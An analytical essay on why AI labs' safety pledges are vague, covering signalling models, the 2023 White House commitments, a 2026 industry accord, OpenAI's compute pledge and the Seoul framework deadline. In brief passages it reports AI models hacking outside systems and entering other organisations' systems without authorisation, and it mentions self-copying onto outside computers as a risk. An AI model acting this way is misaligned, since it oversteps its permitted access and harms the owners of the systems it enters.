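| "0.75" (the truth) | 28% | 28% |
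| "1.5" | 63% | 28% |
| "0" | 8% | 4% |
| Several values, or blank | not available | 40% |

Leaders told the precise truth equally often whether or not they could be vague, so the vague messages replaced lies.

Followers had reason to be suspicious of vague messages. When the value was 1.5 and vague messages were available, leaders contributed and stated the value precisely in 76% of cases. If a leader contributed and said "0.75 or 1.5", the chance that the value was 1.5 was only 7%, although leaders sent that message too rarely for the figure to be reliable. Followers still contributed 71% of the time after that message, which was not significantly different from the 87% after "1.5". They did respond to bad news in the sessions with only precise messages, where just a third contributed after a leader contributed and said "0.75".

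If labs behave like these leaders, they will be precise about reassuring results and vague about awkward ones. A regulator should then worry when a lab that usually publishes numbers describes a result only in words. Labs have the same motive to make vague promises. A lab that misses an exact deadline has plainly broken its word, but one that promised "adequate" safeguards can argue that its safeguards were adequate. Legal penalties for false statements strengthen this motive if they apply only to statements precise enough to be proved false.

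The experiment is weaker evidence about vagueness that hides harm, because its vague messages helped pairs reach a result that was good for both players. Some people may lie or shade the truth more readily for that purpose than to hide a danger. But other experiments also suggest that people are reluctant to lie. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use free messages, destroy some of their own money to seem more credible, or do both, and found that Kartik's model fitted the results best.

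### Leaving terms out of a contract

Economists usually blame incomplete contracts on the cost of drafting them or on people's limited foresight. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argued that a well-designed contract may be incomplete on purpose. When some conduct can't be verified, it is often best to leave other conduct unspecified too, even if it could be verified.

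Suppose a lab can test its model carefully or carelessly, and the regulator can see which it did but couldn't prove it in court. Careful testing costs the lab 3, and quick approval is worth 5 to it. If their agreement guarantees quick approval, the lab gets 5 by being careless and only 2 by being careful. If the agreement leaves the timing to the regulator, and the regulator approves quickly only after careful tests, the lab gets 2 by being careful and nothing by being careless. Leaving the timing open lets the regulator respond to conduct it can't prove.

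This argument justifies giving discretion to the overseer. Safety frameworks give most of the discretion to the lab being overseen, so the argument gives little support to a clause that lets the lab decide whether its own safeguards are adequate. It applies better to the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review on its own initiative.

A precise commitment can also distort a lab's behavior. If outsiders can check the date of a test but not its quality, a lab that promises a date has reason to run a weaker test to finish on time. Leaving the date open removes that pressure but deprives outsiders of one of the few things they could have checked.

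Kathryn Spier's 1992 article *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling* argues that someone with private information may leave a useful clause out of a contract because asking for it would reveal bad news. Similarly, if a lab published detailed plans for responding to one of its models copying itself onto outside computers, readers might conclude that the lab thought this more likely than its competitors did. A lab that was only slightly worried would then leave the plans out, which would make publishing them look even worse.

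This reason can explain missing clauses better than vague ones, and it fits frontier labs only partly, because they already discuss mass death openly in their frameworks. But it clearly predicts that the missing clauses should appear if a law or a common template required them of every lab, because including them would then reveal nothing about any one lab.

### Noise that makes it easier to admit danger

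Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura showed in 2007 that random errors in communication can help both the sender and the receiver. Serra-Garcia and colleagues explain that the errors reduce the conflict between the two. Lipman's theorem covers only people with the same interests, so this result doesn't contradict it.

In Crawford and Sobel's game, a bias of 0.3 is too large for the regulator to believe anything the lab says. If labs with a risk above 0.9 said "dangerous" and the rest said "acceptable", the regulator would respond with restrictions of 0.95 and 0.45. But a lab with a risk of 0.95 wants a restriction of 0.65, which is closer to 0.45 than to 0.95. It would therefore say "acceptable", and the regulator could not trust that message.

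Now suppose that 7.4% of "acceptable" messages accidentally reach the regulator as "dangerous". Some "dangerous" messages now come from labs with much safer models, so the regulator responds to them with 0.75 instead of 0.95. The lab at 0.95 prefers 0.75 to 0.45, so it admits the danger. A lab at exactly 0.9 wants 0.60, halfway between those two responses, so it is indifferent between the two messages, and 0.9 remains the boundary between labs that send "acceptable" and labs that send "dangerous". The regulator's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.071, and the lab's falls by the same amount.

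A vague term might work similarly. If labs with fairly safe models sometimes have to use the same label as labs with dangerous ones, the label is less damaging and labs will be more willing to accept it. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" is somewhat like this.

The noise helps only because the lab can't remove it. A lab with a safe model would want to correct the error, and a lab that writes its own framework could do so by choosing clearer words. So the theory is a better reason for a legislature or standards body to use a blurred category than for a lab to adopt one voluntarily. The theory is also about reports of danger, so it gives no reason to make a promise vague.

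### When nobody knows the right rule

A lab may promise "adequate" safeguards because it doesn't know what they will need to be. Lipman points out that contracts often call for "appropriate care" or "all due speed" because the parties fear circumstances they can't yet imagine. Lipman also suggests that the vagueness may be in people's thinking and not just their language, since they often "have a vague view of the world". Anthropic has defended its own flexibility partly on these grounds.

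A short calculation shows when that defence succeeds. Let θ be the right level of safeguards at some future date. When the lab writes its commitment, θ is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from μ). As before, the public's loss is the squared gap between the actual level of safeguards and θ, and *b* is the lab's bias, here towards weaker safeguards.

The best fixed rule sets safeguards at μ. The public's expected loss is then

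E[(μ − θ)²] = σ².

With full discretion, the lab waits until it knows θ and chooses θ − *b*. The loss is

(θ − *b* − θ)² = *b*².

So the fixed rule is better when the lab's bias (*b*) is greater than the uncertainty about what will prove right (σ).

Suppose the right level of security two years from now will be either 30 or 70 on a scale of 100, with equal probability, and the public's loss is the square of the error. A rule fixed at 50 will be wrong by 20 either way, so the loss is 400. A lab biased toward 10 points less security than the public wants would choose 20 or 60, so the loss is only 100 and the public should prefer discretion. A year later, better tests have narrowed the possibilities to 45 and 55. The loss from the rule falls to 25, while the loss from discretion is still 100. The public should now prefer the rule, although the lab is no less trustworthy. A larger bias can also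 make the rule preferable. If competition raised the bias from 10 to 25 while the possibilities were still 30 and 70, the loss from discretion would be 625, and the rule would be better from the start.

A rule can vary with circumstances. For example, a framework with capability thresholds can require 30 below a threshold and 70 above it. The comparison between rules and discretion therefore depends on the uncertainty that remains after the rule accounts for everything its drafters could foresee and measure. Discretion can improve little if the thresholds track the danger well, but the remaining uncertainty may be large if the danger takes a form that nobody tests for, and nobody can calculate σ for events they haven't imagined. The squared loss also treats excessive and insufficient safeguards as equally bad. If insufficient safeguards could cause a disaster, the comparison shifts towards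 a rule, and towards a stricter one than the average.

Every biased lab would prefer discretion to a fixed rule at μ, because with discretion it gets exactly what it wants, while under the rule its expected loss is σ² + *b*². An honest lab facing great uncertainty and a self-serving lab facing almost none will therefore both ask for flexibility, and readers can't tell them apart by the request. Readers can learn more from whether a lab makes its terms more precise as its tests improve.

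A regulator could instead keep the decision and ask the lab for information. In Crawford and Sobel's game with a bias of 0.12, a regulator who relies on the lab's two believable messages has an expected loss of 0.035. Letting the lab decide reduces the expected loss to 0.014, because the lab uses everything it knows. As Kartik recounts, Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a decision-maker should prefer cheap talk to full delegation only when the conflict of interest is large enough. Kartik found that with moderately high lying costs, asking can be better than delegating even when the conflict is small. Penalties for misleading a regulator could therefore weaken the case for leaving decisions to labs.

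The regulator can also combine a precise minimum with discretion above it. In the same game, the best minimum equals the bias, *b*. Labs with risks between 0 and 2*b* then choose *b*, the midpoint of that range, and the others choose freely. The expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. At a bias of 0.12, the minimum reduces the loss slightly, from 0.014 under full discretion to 0.012. At a bias of 0.25, it reduces the loss by a third, from 0.063 to 0.042. A precise minimum is therefore most useful for the most biased labs, even if everything above it has to stay vague.

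### Predictions for real commitments

| Explanation | Where vagueness or silence should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Several audiences | Public statements on matters where readers want different things | Private channels, or readers who respond to vagueness by acting against the lab |
| Cost of lying | Awkward results and promises the lab may break, alongside precise good news | Readers who treat vagueness as bad news |
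| Conduct that can't be verified | Terms closely tied to the quality of work that outsiders can't prove | Better ways to verify that work |
| Fear of revealing bad news | Worst-case events, often with no clause at all | A requirement that covers every lab at once |
| Helpful noise | Categories set by outsiders for reporting danger | Sharper categories, at the price of fewer admissions |
| Honest uncertainty | New dangers with immature tests | Better tests and more experience |

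## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

American AI companies have twice signed a joint safety pledge at the White House, in July 2023 under President Joe Biden and in September 2026 under President Donald Trump. Neither pledge carries a penalty, so both depend heavily on whether outsiders can tell if a company has kept its word. A year before the second pledge, an audit of the first identified what made it difficult for outsiders to tell.

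### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They committed to:

1. test models for dangers by trying to make them misbehave (known as red-teaming), using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
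4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer

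Some of the wording is too vague to test. Under the commitment on risks to society, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". Almost any company does a little of each, and the text doesn't specify how much is enough.

The pledge was also unclear about which models it covered. The July version applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier. A company that released a model about as good as GPT-4 could argue that the pledge did not cover it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, which closed this gap for companies behind the leaders.

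### Scoring sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) audited all sixteen signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken word for word from the text, such as "protect children". A company earned a point for an indicator if evidence it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the words required.

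The researchers had to supply much of the precision themselves. To decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, for example, they looked for documents that identified the team and indicated that it had adequate resources or real authority. This test was still vague, because it relied on the word "adequate". Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them. They call that substantial agreement, but two people awarding points at random, at the same rate that companies earned them, would have agreed about half the time. The researchers named the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of their disagreements.

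The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The two extra months explain little of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signers' existing business better. The six highest scorers were all early signers and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. Inflection, the only early signer outside the Forum, scored 37%, so signing early did not by itself guarantee a high score.

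Companies scored highest on the commitment on recognising AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because many companies made no audio or image models and received full marks by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none earned full marks.) Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities had the second-lowest average, 34%, although companies have good reason to publicize these rewards so that people claim them.

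All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

### What published evidence can show

A company can score zero and still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Suppose that 60% of companies protect their model weights properly and half of those publish evidence of it. An audit would award points to 30% of companies, and 43% of the companies without points would be keeping their promise. Still, at least one company published enough to satisfy each indicator on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

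A point is only limited evidence that a company kept a pledge. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, leaving out leaks, journalism and outside research. They also gave credit for a useful step even if something else the company did undermined it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

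The audit also could not show whether the pledge changed anything. A company that would have tested its models anyway scores the same as one that started testing because it had signed. Keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice is also poor evidence that a company will keep one that requires a large sacrifice.

The audit is most informative about *p*, the probability that outsiders notice a breach. The researchers reviewed hundreds of documents but could not establish that the company had done what it promised for almost half of the 480 combinations. A company that had quietly ignored those parts of the pledge would have faced little risk of exposure. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, fit the companies that sign them, and require public reports, for example six months after signing.

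### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and an executive order he issued the same day replaced "artificial intelligence" with it in government usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledge.

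The Accord commits each company to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
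- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the text, mentions no deadline for any of the four layers. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

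Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and argued that AI firms should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But a moral obligation adds to *L*, the loss from a breach, only if employees or customers find out about the breach and care.

Congress made none of this compulsory. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who appeared with the executives at the White House, offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill that Senator Mark Warner was promoting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner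 vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The Accord doesn't require companies to report on their progress, so it produces almost no public evidence of compliance. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November fit the Accord's layer on external evaluation, but the Accord may not have caused them. Labs' safety frameworks already provided for some internal or outside oversight, so some signatories may have complied with much of the Accord when they signed it.

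The public learned more about one signatory's internal controls from the press. As Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Months later, the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team of the kind the Accord describes might have forced the executives to respond. But if the team had failed, the Accord wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell the public.

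### Three years of experience

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the current frontier | "Frontier models" |
| Responsibility inside the company | "Trust and safety teams", with no stated powers | A team to check the controls and an independent board committee |
| Outside checks | External red-teaming and rewards for finding flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator |
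| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests | None required |
| Protection of model weights | A separate commitment | Not among the four layers |
| Relation to law | Applies until regulations cover the same issues | "It may make sense" to turn the steps into law "over time" |
| Penalties | None | None |

The Accord is more precise than the 2023 pledge about who has to check a company's safety work. An outsider could find out fairly easily whether a company has an independent board committee, and could ask it to name its auditor. The earlier pledge to "empower" a team gave outsiders nothing as concrete to check.

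The Accord is no more precise about what the checkers should look for. Controls must be "robust" and work "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designed its monitoring to catch half of all dangerous behaviour, and the monitoring caught half, an auditor could truthfully report that it was working as intended. None of the layers includes a capability threshold or a minimum standard of security.

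The clause on hacking comes closest to a promise about results. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, and Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. One more such incident would break the promise on a strict reading, but on a looser one a company keeps its word if it has sensible controls, even if the model gets past them. This clause is easier to check than the rest because the victim of a hack may notice it without the company's help.

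The thresholds are probably missing because the six companies, one of which mainly sells chips, have different frameworks and could agree quickly only on a page of general terms. The 2025 audit had warned against giving the same promises to companies with different businesses. Honest uncertainty is a weaker explanation, because knowledge about testing has grown since 2023 and several signatories already use capability thresholds in their own frameworks. Those signatories could at least have promised to have a third party check their thresholds, each against its own policy.

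The Accord also drops public reporting, the 2023 commitment that outsiders could check most easily. Judged by Wang and colleagues' recommendations, the Accord is somewhat more precise than the 2023 commitments but harder for the public to verify.

### What the Accord leaves alone

Gan argues that the Accord misses the main source of danger, because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that moves faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, but the other labs bear part of that risk, so each lab moves faster than it would if all three decided together.

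The baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when labs race, a figure taken from a scenario rather than from data. In that baseline, labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. If audits pushed every lab to spend 25% on safety, racing would become less dangerous, so the labs would race harder and raise capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if all labs also had to follow a common limit on capability research.

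These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the gap between racing and a common limit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work, and the audits in the Accord might catch faults that extra spending on safety would miss. But the model helps explain why rivals could all sign. The Accord doesn't require any of them to slow down, which is probably the biggest sacrifice they could have promised.

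### A text that many can sign

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had to suit an even wider group. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

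Suppose three companies would accept outside tests of 20%, 50% and 80% of their new models, respectively. The highest minimum that all three would sign is 20%. If the pledge instead calls for tests "where appropriate", each can sign and follow its own view, and they might test 50% on average. Vague wording can therefore produce more testing than a precise minimum, as long as companies do what they privately consider right. But if the least willing company tested nothing, nobody could prove that it had broken its promise.

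Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, even though its wording was vague. Google and Meta had signed the Accord six weeks earlier.

### Pledging to keep a law away

Companies may make voluntary promises so that governments don't impose compulsory rules. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out a theory of this in their 2000 article on pollution, *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their theory, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to pay for a campaign for a law. If firms have already done enough, the extra benefit of a law is no longer worth the cost of the campaign.

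A simplified version shows how much firms must offer. Let *m* be the protection a law would provide, *v* the protection firms provide voluntarily, *K* the cost of a campaign and *q* its chance of success. The public campaigns only if

*q* × (*m* − *v*) > *K*,

so the least that firms can offer to prevent a campaign is

*v* = *m* − *K*/*q*,

or nothing if that is negative.

Suppose a law would provide 10 units of protection and campaigning for it costs the equivalent of 4. To prevent the campaign, firms must provide 6 units of protection themselves if it is sure to succeed, 2 if it has an even chance, and none if its chance is 40% or less. Firms should therefore do the most when a law looks likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found evidence for this. Firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

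Pre-empting a law can leave the public no worse off. When a campaign is sure to succeed, the public gets 6 units from the firms without campaigning, or 10 units from a law minus the 4 units it uses up in campaigning. The firms do better by avoiding the law. But this assumes that firms deliver the 6 units and that the public can see it. If a pledge persuades legislators that companies provide 6 units when they actually provide 1, the public ends up 5 units worse off. Firms can therefore pre-empt a law with the least effort by making a pledge that nobody can check, as long as legislators believe it.

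The events of September 2026 fit the theory only in part. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said the window for passing a law before the elections was "essentially shut". So when the companies signed the Accord on 29 September, the immediate threat of legislation had mostly passed. The theory predicts a weak offer in those circumstances, and the Accord was weak. But the theory doesn't explain why the companies offered anything, unless they were worried about the next Congress.

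The companies had other reasons to sign. The president wanted an agreement, and Zuckerberg said its purpose was to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. The government may have wanted to avoid a law more than some of the companies did. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A pledge can help politicians justify doing nothing even if its signatories would accept a law.

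### Pledging as a first step towards law

On the opposite reading, a voluntary pledge lets companies and governments try out rules before they become compulsory. The 2023 pledge fits this reading better than the Accord does. The 2023 signatories said they intended to follow the pledge until regulations covered the same issues, which suggests they expected regulation. Three months after the pledge, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

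Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and, in June 2026, created a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The companies' 2023 promises remained in place after he revoked the order, which was built on similar ideas. Voluntary practice has had a more lasting influence on the state and European laws that built on the labs' own safety frameworks.

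The Accord allows for a law but doesn't commit anyone to supporting one. Both supporters and opponents of regulation can sign the words "It may make sense". Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility". OpenAI's conduct is also evidence against the idea that every signatory wanted to block a law. Two weeks before the signing, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks. But supporting talks requires little of a company, which may do it to shape a bill or to ensure that its rivals face the same costs.

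A better test would be a bill that copied the Accord's four layers and added published audits and penalties. Companies that already meant to keep their promises would spend little more under such a law than under the Accord, and they would gain assurance that their rivals were doing the same. If signatories lobbied against the bill, that would be strong evidence that they had signed the Accord to avoid enforceable commitments.

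## OpenAI's compute pledge and the Seoul publication deadline

The White House pledges contained almost no numbers or dates, which made them hard to check. Two other promises look more precise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fixed share of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris the following February. Anyone could see which companies had kept the Seoul promise, but outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping its own.

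### Twenty percent of what?

OpenAI made its compute pledge when it launched Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

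The percentage is exact, but OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it had secured, or whether the total included chips it had ordered but not yet received. "To date" also fixed the base at July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. Journalists often missed this. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, and a 2026 article in The Next Web still described it as "20% of the company's compute".

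The timing was just as unclear. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year when it made the pledge, and that this doubled every year, reaching 800 in the fourth.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of all computing power |
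|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything, as the company grows | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's compute pledge requires 15 times as much computing power as the least generous. OpenAI could get public credit for the larger amount while providing only the smaller one. Under the least generous reading, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

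The pledge also left unclear which teams would get the computing power. OpenAI introduced the pledge alongside the new team, which it called its "chief basic research bet", but added that it expected "many teams to contribute". The company promised to share the research results broadly but did not commit to reporting how much computing power the research used, and it named no outsider to check.

### What the team received

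Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power…* (Kahn, 2024) reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised share. The team got its compute through the company's quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The sixth said the team had been short from the start.

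The six sources were anonymous and may have sympathised with a team that had lost an internal contest for resources. But they agreed on the main point, Leike supported it under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. This is good evidence that the team did not get 20% in its first ten months. It doesn't show whether the team got 5%, which would have been enough on one reading of the pledge, or how much compute other teams used on the same problem.

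Outsiders might easily have learned nothing about how OpenAI handled its compute pledge. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was fixing it. Even an unenforced clause can keep people quiet, and some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing equity.

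### OpenAI's answer

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, first responded to the criticism in general terms. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they said that meeting the company's safety bar might delay releases and that this would be "ok". OpenAI also said it was spreading the team's work across the company.

US senators then asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge, NDTV reported. It said it had always intended the computing power for safety work throughout the company, not for one team. By saying yes, OpenAI avoided having to give a percentage.

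The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI, since it mentioned many teams. But on 1 August 2024 Altman described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company", which is much broader than aligning AI smarter than people. In 2023 OpenAI had said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work also counts, OpenAI might keep the promise without doing any more research on the original problem.

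OpenAI can measure how much compute its safety work uses, as it did for the monitoring it announced in August 2026, which adds about 20% overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the pledge's 20% is a coincidence, but under Altman's broader description the monitoring could count towards the pledge.

### Who published a framework

The Seoul signatories agreed on 21 May 2024 to publish a framework for severe risks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, announced that the companies had also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the UK government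 added more names to its list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments. By March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve frameworks, including one that xAI still labelled a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records what the other signatories did.

| Result | Signatories |
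|---|---|
| Published a framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Published a draft in February 2025 and a full version in August | xAI |
| Published a related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

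IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. xAI's draft was mostly placeholders, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors companies' promises about AI, applied a stricter test. Nine days after the deadline, it concluded that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fulfilled the whole commitment. It included Meta among them, even though Meta had published a framework.

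The deadline probably had some effect, since the number of frameworks rose from three to twelve in ten months, though some companies might have published anyway. Pressure seems to have faded after the date passed, since METR still counted twelve nine months later, in December 2025. In that time xAI finished its draft, but no other signatory produced a first framework. The deadline never applied to Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers that had not signed.

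### Google and the meaning of a release

The Seoul deadline applied to frameworks, not to the documents in which companies report safety tests of particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google said the March version was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model.

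Both sides could agree on the dates, but they disagreed about whether giving the public an experimental model counted as a release that required documentation. The signatories had promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but had not agreed on how soon after a release they had to report.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the updated mode scored 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had run additional evaluations, which confirmed the mode was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1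 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, which is consistent with the timing but not proven by it.

### When reputation can enforce a promise

None of these promises carried a fine when the companies made them, so a company that broke one mainly risked its reputation. Let *g* be the company's one-time gain from breaking a promise, such as the value of chips moved from safety research to products. Let *q* be the probability that outsiders detect the breach, and *v* the amount the company then loses in every later period because people trust it less. The company weights each period by δ relative to the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 1 next period matters as much as a loss of 0.9 now.

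If outsiders detect the breach, the total loss is

δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + … = δ*v*/(1 − δ).

The lab keeps its promise if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

*g* ≤ *q*δ*v*/(1 − δ).

This is the earlier condition for keeping a burdensome promise, except that the loss is now spread over time. Suppose *g* is 10, *v* is 2 and δ is 0.9. The total loss after detection is 0.9 × 2/0.1, or 18, so *q* must be at least 10/18, or about 0.56. If outsiders are less likely than that to catch the lab, the lab does better by breaking its promise.

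Reputation works badly if the lab is impatient. If δ falls to 0.8, the total loss is only 8, so the lab breaks its promise even if detection is certain. A lab that expects the next year or two to decide a race with its rivals may be this impatient. Reputation also works badly if people forget quickly. With δ at 0.9, they must penalise the lab for at least eight periods before the loss exceeds 10.

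To detect a breach of OpenAI's pledge, outsiders had to learn how much computing power the team received and agree that this amount broke the promise. If the chance of the first were 70% and the chance of the second, given the first, were 50%, *q* would be 0.35 and the expected loss 6.3, too small to deter a breach worth 10. OpenAI could have raised *q* by publishing its July 2023 computing total and a yearly account of how much it had used for alignment. Even certain detection would deter a breach only if the lost trust mattered to the company. Kahn's report led people to question OpenAI's other promises, but nobody has measured how much this harmed the company.

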